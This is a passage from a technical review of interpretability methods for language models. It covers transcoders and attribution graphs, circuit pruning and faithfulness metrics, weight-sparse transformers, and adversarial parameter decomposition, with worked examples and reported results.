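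Shabalin and Piotrowski measured something similar in Gemma 3 4B by comparing how the outputs of an MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in each input. A similarity of 1 would mean the two responses have the same pattern. In the layer they studied most closely, the similarity was about 0.3. The features that matched single neurons scored about the same by themselves, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05. Olah expects superposition to add irrelevant patterns to the MLP's response, so a perfect match may not be desirable. But 0.3 is low enough to suggest that much of the transcoder's computation differs from the MLP's.

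Cross-layer transcoders have a further problem, because they can skip steps. Lange, RGRGRG and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

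If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer needs the first layer's results to compute ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the final answer. Someone relying on these features to explain the network would conclude that the second layer's answer does not depend on the first layer's results, but cutting that connection breaks the real network.

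The training method encourages this shortcut. With a TopK rule, an active feature can write to any number of later layers and still count only once toward the limit on active features. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. If one feature writes two perpendicular vectors of length 1, their combined length is √2, or about 1.41, while two features that write one such vector each have a total length of 2.

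The evidence that this happens in language models is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, and its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas in per-layer transcoders the features were spread evenly. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. The shift was less extreme in the transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B, where the middle layers had the most active features, although the last layer had fewer than one on average.

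One reader of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* objected that a difference in method only matters if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and asked for an example where the toy transcoder fails. That standard seems reasonable if the goal is only to predict behaviour, but it is less suitable for finding out whether a model works out an answer in steps or looks it up, because a transcoder that skips steps would make both look the same.

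### Testing the explanation in the original model

The main reply to these objections is that researchers can treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues did this with the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had one path for the last digits and another for the approximate size of the answer. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The approximate size stayed the same, but the last digit changed to 8, as in 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the two paths are at least partly separate in the original model. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the account of the last digit is incomplete.

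Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of switching the first feature off. Since the researchers switched off every feature in these graphs, the result does not depend on choosing convincing examples.

Some of this agreement is almost automatic because the researchers kept attention fixed during the tests, as they did when building the graphs. The direct effect of one feature on the next therefore follows from the same calculation, and only the effects further along the chain are a real test. In the case studies, they also usually changed several features together, chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. The tests are therefore better evidence for the general direction of an effect than for its size.

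Interventions also cannot easily reveal a step that is missing from the graph, because nobody knows to test it. Lange and colleagues found such a case by using two kinds of transcoder to study how Gemma 2 2B processes the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders contained features that the cross-layer transcoder lacked, and changing the strength of those features affected the model's output.

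Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over the following layers, so a link between nearby layers in one of these graphs is much more reliable than a long chain. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones, even though they reconstructed the activations better.

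## Cutting a model down to the circuit for one task

Replacing every MLP with learned features tests an explanation of the whole model, but the replacements have so far lost a lot of accuracy. A less ambitious approach is to pick one task, keep the original components needed for it, and ablate the rest. The small set of components that remain, together with their connections, is called a circuit and is said to carry out that task.

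### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 attention heads that account for most of the model's performance on this task. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this signal to reduce attention to "John", and a third group attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

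To run these heads without the others, they set every other head to its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes which name it should be. They left all the MLP layers on, so the circuit covers only the attention part of the computation. The model could not do the task when every MLP after the first layer was switched off.

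A good circuit should be sufficient, necessary and minimal. It is sufficient if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when everything else is ablated, necessary if the model fails the task without it, and minimal if removing any part of it would hurt performance on the task.

Researchers often measure the first two properties with formulas like those that Arora and colleagues use. Let m be some measure of performance on the task, such as how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John":

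sufficiency = (m of the circuit alone − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

The necessity score uses m of the model without the circuit as the first term, and it should be close to 0. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.6 and the model without the circuit 0.4, then the first score is 0.9 and the necessity score is 0.1. Many papers call the first score faithfulness, but it only compares outputs, and a circuit can produce the right outputs in a different way from the full model.

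Sufficiency, necessity and minimality can conflict when a network has backup components. Take the earlier example in which the output is max(a, b) and both values are 1. Component a alone is sufficient and minimal, but it is not necessary, because the output stays at 1 without it. The pair is sufficient and necessary, but it is not minimal, because removing either one leaves the output at 1. GPT-2 has such backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally do little began copying it.

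*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the three properties into statistical tests. For sufficiency, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the examples. For necessity, the scores of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's scores across examples. For minimality, removing any of the circuit's connections should do more damage than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

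Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed only minimality, and two, including the circuit for Mary and John, passed none. The sufficiency test is very strict, since a circuit that did even slightly worse than the model on every example would fail it. The failures on minimality are harder to excuse, because in two of the discovered circuits Shi and colleagues could remove 20 percent of the connections with little effect. The discovered circuits still matched the models much better than random circuits did.

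### Learning which parts to keep

Wang and colleagues found their attention heads through many separate experiments, but automatic methods are faster. One kind removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal hurts performance too much. Another ranks components by an attribution score and keeps the highest-scoring ones, but a ranking by individual effects can miss components that can substitute for each other. In the max(a, b) example, leave-one-out gives both components a score of zero, so such a ranking could discard both.

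Pruning with learned masks considers all the components together. Each component gets a mask, which is 1 if the component stays and 0 if it goes, and the network runs with

value used = mask × own activation + (1 − mask) × replacement value

Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to minimize

loss on the task + λ × number of components kept

If λ is 0.001, a component is worth keeping if it lowers the loss by 0.01, but not if it lowers it by only 0.0005. A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope for training to follow. One solution is to run the network with hard switches but calculate gradients as if each switch were a smooth curve. Li and Janson instead sample some masks at values between 0 and 1 during training. On the sentences about Mary and John, their method found a circuit of 385 connections, 52 percent fewer than the smallest circuit of similar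 quality from the method that removes connections one at a time.

The replacement value affects both which circuit the search finds and how good it looks. Li and Janson's own choice, optimal ablation, uses the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average KL divergence between the original model and the model with the component fixed at a

No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Resampling, for example, picks a constant at random each time, and the average damage from many constants cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. When a whole circuit is pruned, the constants are trained along with the masks.

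Among circuits of 1,000 connections, each optimized for its own ablation method, damage was lowest under optimal ablation. It was about 1.5 times as high when the replacement values came from the same sentence with different names, 2.6 times as high under mean ablation and 8.3 times as high under resampling. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built one did only 29 percent less damage. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-built one did 84 or 85 percent less damage than it did.

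The same set of heads therefore looks close to the best possible under optimal ablation and very poor under the other methods. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, because the people who built the circuit understood the mechanism well and probably included the parts that matter. But the earlier concern that tuned constants carry information about the task is greater here, because testing a whole circuit requires far more constants than testing a single component.

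The replacement value is one of six choices about how to ablate that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Others include the size of the components, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and whether to do so at every token. No two of the published studies they compared made all the same choices, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

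### Training models to have small circuits

Even a good search cannot find a readable circuit if the model does not contain one. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers that lack almost all of these connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

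The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right token a probability of 86 percent. They fixed every node outside the circuit at its average over the training data. After pruning, they rescaled the circuit's final scores, though they are unsure this step is justified.

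The nodes in the sparse model's circuits are very small, such as one neuron or one number that a layer reads from the residual stream, and each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. When compared at the same task loss, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting a circuit from its model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits also passed a test of necessity.

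Some of the sixteenfold difference may come from how circuit size is measured. Gao and colleagues mainly count edges, and in a dense model nearly every possible connection between two kept nodes is an edge. A circuit from a dense model would therefore have more edges than one from a sparse model even if both had the same number of nodes.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Ten layers later, the first neuron determines where an attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies a positive or negative number, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

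This is a full account of the circuit, with no error terms and no frozen attention patterns. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think so few edges might let someone find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. But when they looked at the nodes across all the training data, only some had exactly the same meaning everywhere.

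A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 0.10, so the circuit gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the circuit will probably mistake it for a flat one.

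Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full, unpruned model, which did fail on long nested lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. This is much better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the task, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

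To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, and rescaled other values to compensate. They studied only three circuits this closely, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. The researchers could follow these steps but doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task.

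### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because the fastest units on AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and run no faster when most of the numbers are zero. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match the best models.

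Within a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. So far, the circuits have not stayed readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a special model is a downside of the approach. However, that model's connections are certain to be sparse, without the many interference weights found in an ordinary network.

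To learn about existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, a pair of small maps called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalizes poor predictions when a computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to the other.

They then changed a single node in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. When they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and altered the sparse node for quote type, the dense model's probability of a single closing quote rose steeply. A similar change had a weaker effect on another task, deciding whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results show that a readable node in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, at least in four-layer models, but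 not that the dense model has the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Pruning searches for any small set of parts that performs the task, which may not be the set the model relies on. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on children's stories and repeated the main experiment with three language tasks. Sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes on two tasks, but the advantage was weak and inconsistent on the third.

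Drori then invented a nonsense task. The correct next word was "when" after a phrase beginning "when Rita", and "is" after the same phrase about Leo. No model trained on ordinary stories would have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05. The real version of the task, which calls for "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit. However, since pruning can find a circuit for behaviour the model does not have, finding one does not by itself show that the circuit is real.

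The circuits for real tasks also differed from the models they came from. In the full model, one head attended to the name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, which worked only because the remaining parts were inactive everywhere except at the name. In another circuit, a node that was positive on male names in the full model became negative on female names after pruning.

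The most serious failures appeared on new inputs. In one task, the model read a sentence that named two people and had to predict "him" or "her" to match the first person. The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first name or by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori pruned the largest model 100 times from different random starts. Many of the successful runs produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender, which showed that these circuits used the second method. The full model was right on 81 percent of the same-gender sentences.

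Pruning can also remove components that have large effects in the model but cancel each other out. Suppose three components add 5, −5 and 1 to the score of the right answer. Removing the first two leaves the total at 1, so a circuit containing only the third looks perfect. A commenter on Drori's post reports a similar problem in other work and suggests ablating random or deliberately harmful selections of the parts outside the circuit. Removing only the component that adds 5, for example, would lower the total to −4 and reveal the omission.

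These results do not directly refute Gao and colleagues. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, though *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* reported the opposite. Drori later thought that mean ablation, which would have needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, might have been more faithful. The bracket counter also correctly predicted what the full model would do on new inputs, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed. But only a few circuits have been tested this way, and the sixteenfold figure comes from pruning alone.

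### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be necessary for a task and still reveal little about it. Li and Subramani therefore measure two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts are important on most examples of the task, and specific if the task depends on it more than on the circuits for other tasks.

As described earlier, heads and MLP blocks were far more consistent than neurons. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani zero-ablated one task's common core at a time, meaning the parts selected in at least half of its examples, and calculated

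specificity gap = accuracy lost from ablating the task's own core − average accuracy lost from ablating the other tasks' cores

The gap was 0.7 percentage points for heads and blocks, but 29.4 points for neurons. With mean ablation, the gaps were 1.6 and 36.1 points, so the contrast does not depend on using zero as the ablation value.

The selection rule makes some of the overlap unavoidable. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for each example contained 24 of the model's 234 attention heads and MLP blocks. For addition, nearly all 24 were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of those. Two circuits made up entirely of MLP blocks would have to share at least 22 of them. An addition circuit is therefore close to a list of the model's MLP blocks, which any task would need.

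The scoring method also affects the results. The figures above come from a form of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. With a second method, relevance patching, the gap was still larger for neurons (26.8 points) than for heads and blocks (5.4 points), but the circuits were largely different. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. In this comparison, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

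Replacing neurons with learned features did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent, although they needed about a tenth as many parts.

In the task with Mary and John, ablating the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating the top 10 percent of features for each example separately reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next. A single list of shared features would therefore leave out the ones that pick out the name.

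### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues had more success with fixed sets of neurons on a narrower task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how much more strongly it predicted "are" than "is". They ranked neurons with relevance patching on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-ranked ones, set the others to their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both sufficiency and necessity.

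Earlier studies concluded that neurons were a poor choice for circuits, partly because they treated each number in an MLP layer's output as a unit, though every such number mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching to relevance patching closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features, without the reconstruction errors those features introduce.

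The task probably explains part of the success. All the sentences follow a few templates and depend on a single distinction between singular and plural, so the same neurons can be useful every time. Li and Subramani used the same kind of unit on broader tasks and found few neurons in common. A circuit also includes the connections between neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned those too, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a score of just over 80 percent, compared with 9 for closing a string in a sparse model.

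In a case study, the researchers asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution identified 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, usually as the labels suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. One neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

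These interventions are good evidence that the 23 neurons contribute to the steps their labels describe. The other 234 neurons also passed the threshold for importance, but the explanation involving Dallas, Texas and Austin does not cover what they do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Why good circuits do not add up to a share of performance

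Researchers cannot add up the scores of individual circuits to get the share of a model's overall performance they have explained, because each score is a percentage of performance on a different, hand-picked set of examples. If 20 tasks together made up 1 percent of the tokens in ordinary code, perfect circuits for all of them would leave the loss on the other 99 percent unexplained. Nobody has a list of non-overlapping tasks that covers everything a language model does.

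Even within a task, the usual score measures only part of the prediction. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of sentences like the one about Mary and John, but the right name's probability averages only 49 percent. Most of the remaining probability goes to words other than the two names, such as "the". A circuit that accounts for the choice between "Mary" and "John" does not explain how the model predicts that a name is likely, and the averages that Wang and colleagues substituted for the other heads preserved the information that a name is likely.

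Circuits for different tasks also share parts. If two circuits rely on the same MLP block, adding their scores counts the block twice. And two circuits that each work alone can fail when run together. In the example with components that add 5, −5 and 1, the circuit for the first task keeps only the third. If the circuit for a second task includes the component that adds 5 but not the one that adds −5, running both circuits on the first task gives 6 instead of 1. A direct measure of the circuits' combined performance would be the loss on ordinary text with all the known circuits switched on and everything else ablated.

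Another way to avoid choosing tasks is to examine one part of the model across all of the training data. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for individual weights in MLP layers. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as when the current token is a number between 200 and 299. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the rise in loss, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent. Rules that applied to more than half of all tokens did not count.

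| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, the share was about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects on the loss. These are percentages of weights, not of the loss, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes. Still, the percentages describe the models' behaviour on all the kinds of text the models were trained on, which no collection of task circuits does. The near-zero result for Pythia-70m suggests that single weights are the wrong units for explaining an ordinary dense model.

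## Splitting the weights into simple components

Despite the near-zero result for Pythia-70m, an ordinary model's weights may still divide into readable parts that each span multiple weights. Parameter decomposition searches for such parts by writing the weights as a sum of simpler pieces. It uses training to find pieces such that the model uses only a few of them on any one text.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, explain the idea with the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may lie in many neurons across several layers. One can still write them as a list with a number for every weight in the network, using zeros for weights that play no role in storing the fact. Subtracting this list from the network's weights should change the output only on texts where the network uses the fact. If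 everything the network has learned were stored this way, its weights would be the sum of such lists.

### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues also wanted each component to be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and has low rank. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each component influenced the output. It then summed the components with the highest estimated influence and trained this sum to give the same output as the whole network. They tested the method on three toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. For example, in the toy model of superposition described earlier, it found one component for each feature.

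The method needed far too much memory for a language model, because every component was as large as the network itself. Splitting 28 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 280 billion numbers. Researchers also had to decide in advance how many components to use at a time, although nobody knows the right number for a real model. The method worked only in a narrow range of settings, and it relied on gradients, which can give very inaccurate estimates of the effect of removing something.

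*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems a few months later by replacing the large components with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A mechanism that spans several matrices then consists of several subcomponents, which must be grouped afterwards.

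They also replaced the gradients with a quantity called causal importance. A subcomponent's causal importance on a given input, g, is 0 if one can remove it wholly or partly without changing the network's output, and 1 if one cannot reduce it at all. Measuring this directly would take far too many runs, so small auxiliary networks learn to predict it. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

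mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.7.

Training penalises both high values of g and any difference between the masked network's output and the original's. If the auxiliary network gives a low g to a subcomponent needed for the output, the random masks weaken that subcomponent and the output changes. A high g for an unneeded subcomponent increases the penalty without bringing the output closer to the original's. Training therefore determines how many subcomponents are used on each input, so the number does not have to be chosen by hand.

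This version worked on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences, and to GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one of which was "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The paper warns that with so little data, which may use only a small part of the model, training can write a new computation into the unused subcomponents instead of finding the model's own.

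### Adding an adversary

When Bushnaq and colleagues tried to scale the method to language models, random masks were not a strict enough test. The decompositions looked good on average, but a deliberate search could find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. Their adversarial parameter decomposition includes that search in training.

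The method writes every weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads the pattern v from its input and writes the pattern u to its output. The remainder Δ is the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't cover. Its causal importance is fixed at 0, so the network has to work without it.

One large transformer now predicts the causal importance of every subcomponent at every position in a text. It takes as input the original model's activations from all layers and the whole passage, including later words. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

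At each training step, the method runs the network with two kinds of mask. For one it draws r at random, as before. For the other, an adversary adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to push the output as far as possible from the original model's. The adversary cannot touch a subcomponent whose g is 1. Training combines five penalties:

| Penalty on | Purpose |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original under random masks | Unneeded subcomponents should be removable in a typical combination |
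| KL divergence from the original under the adversary's masks | They should be removable in the worst combination too |
| The sum of the causal importances | Each position should need few subcomponents |
| Subcomponents that many positions need | A subcomponent should not do several unrelated jobs |
| The size of the remainder Δ | The subcomponents should add up to the original weights |

The fourth penalty is new in this version. A rank-one matrix can do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input matches v and another when its input matches the opposite of v. Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of this in some of their decompositions. The third penalty does not discourage it, because one subcomponent needed at 200 positions adds the same penalty as two needed at 100 positions each. The fourth penalty adds s × log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent needed at s positions. This comes to about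 1,530 for the single subcomponent and 1,332 in total for the pair, so it favors splitting.

The authors are not confident that these are the best penalties. The penalties also need to be balanced carefully, because too much weight on the third ruins the reconstruction and too little leaves too many subcomponents in use.

### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

If we only test switching off all the seemingly unneeded subcomponents together, we can miss needed ones whose effects cancel. In the earlier example of components that add 5, −5 and 1 to a score, removing the first two together leaves the score unchanged. An adversary can remove just one of them, so the method must count both as needed.

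The stricter test also rules out the lookup table, in which each training text has its own component. Suppose the whole network is a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and there are three training inputs. The table has a component of weight 2 for each input, plus a fourth component of −4 that no input needs, so the four add up to the original weight. Each input's own component gives the right output by itself, but if another input's component is also left on, the weight is 4 and the output is twice what it should be. A decomposition that reflects the network has one component, of weight 2, which every input needs.

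A case study by Bushnaq and colleagues shows how much this matters for a real prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They froze the subcomponents and looked for the smallest set that still predicted "her". When they switched everything else off, six subcomponents were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. The six suggest a simple explanation, in which one path carries forward the information that "princess" is female and another detects the verb "lost". But when an adversary could switch the other subcomponents partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005.

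Searching with the adversary from the start found a set of 150 subcomponents that gave the answer a probability of 0.443 under attack. Most of the 144 subcomponents outside the six-part circuit probably suppress competing predictions. That circuit can produce the answer, but it leaves out most of what the model does to arrive at it.

A second example supports the same point without an adversary in the final test. The model assigns a probability of 0.547 to closing "< u , v" with ">". Removing the relevant outputs of the second attention layer from the original model lowers this to 0.015. In a circuit with everything unneeded switched off, removing the same outputs leaves the probability at about 1, so someone studying the circuit would wrongly conclude that the layer hardly matters. With adversarial masks, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015. This is a serious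 problem for circuits found by ordinary pruning, which Bushnaq and colleagues say much of the published work relies on.

### How much performance the parts preserve

The main test used a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The method decomposed the 24 matrices in the transformer's attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million parameters, and left the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back as they were. It had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used 9,972. On average, each position in the text needed 205 of those 9,972, or 2.1 percent.

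| Version of the model | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row tests only whether the subcomponents add up to the original weights. Any exact way of writing a matrix as a sum would score 100 percent, including standard ones that explain nothing. The 82.4 percent score therefore shows that little is missing from the full set of subcomponents, but it doesn't measure whether a few of them are enough for any one prediction.

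The fourth row does test that, and of these figures it comes closest to measuring how much performance the identified parts account for. Running only the needed subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, so the right token's probability is typically about a fifth lower. Against a baseline that gives every token the same probability, this would still count as 97 percent of the loss recovered, compared with 11.8 percent of the compute.

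The difference between the second and fourth rows comes from the thousands of subcomponents that the method labels as unneeded. Each may have almost no effect at a given position, but switching them all off raises the loss by 0.22. On average, random masks leave these subcomponents half on, which helps explain why the loss in the third row falls in between.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding the fourth row's test to the training would produce almost perfect results without capturing more of the computation. The network that predicts causal importance has access to everything the original model computed, so it could pass on the answer through its choice of subcomponents. They left the test out of training for this reason, so 11.8 percent is more informative than a higher score from a method trained on its own test. Because the predicting network depends on the original model's computation,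 the reduced model cannot run by itself. The original has to run first to determine which subcomponents to keep.

The result compares well with the 10 percent for GPT-4 with an autoencoder at one layer, since here all the layers are split into components at once. But the two models differ enormously in size, and the score depends on how efficiently each model's training used compute.

### Comparison with transcoders

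Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLPs. At a given level of sparsity, their own method raised the loss less, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or the total number of parameters in use. However, they compared the methods on the model's final output, which they had trained the subcomponents to match, while they had trained the transcoders to match each layer's activations.

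For a fairer test, the researchers trained new transcoders to match the final output as well, and the subcomponents lost their advantage. With 16 active features per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents.

These transcoders did well only under the conditions they had trained in. Some had learned with the original model's activations as input to every layer, and others with inputs that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. Giving the first kind inputs with errors raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5, and giving the second kind clean inputs raised it by 1.6 to 2.2. A transcoder that imitated its MLP accurately should manage with either. The authors conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. The subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. (Oddly, this is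 more than the 0.23 for running the whole model on its needed subcomponents, so the two sets of figures are best kept apart.)

Some of this stability probably comes from the training. The method masks a random selection of the weight matrices at every step, so the subcomponents are trained on a mixture of clean and damaged inputs, while each transcoder was trained under only one condition. Transcoders trained on a similar mixture might be less brittle, but they would still replace the MLP with a different kind of function, whereas subcomponents always stay within the original architecture.

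Bushnaq and colleagues tested readability by showing a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asking the model to pick the odd one out. The subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, as long as causal importances below 0.1 did not count as active. Transcoders trained to match the final output scored worse, so this training improved their predictions but made their features somewhat less readable.

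### Do larger dictionaries find more parts?

Transcoder features tend to split as the dictionary grows. Parameter decomposition should be less prone to this, because if a subcomponent split, its fragments would interfere with one another whenever the masks left several of them on.

To check, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of slots. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were in use, under a stricter definition of "in use" than the one that gave 9,972. Sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. In the transcoders, by contrast, almost every added slot became an active feature. These results are good evidence that the method stops adding subcomponents once it has enough.

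They also looked for direct signs of splitting. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of features had more than one close match in a transcoder with eight times as many features. Only 2.7 percent of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest. This second result is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks. A close match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output vectors, but when they ran the same decomposition from different random starts, a subcomponent's best match averaged only 0.48. Many subcomponents would therefore have no close match, let alone two.

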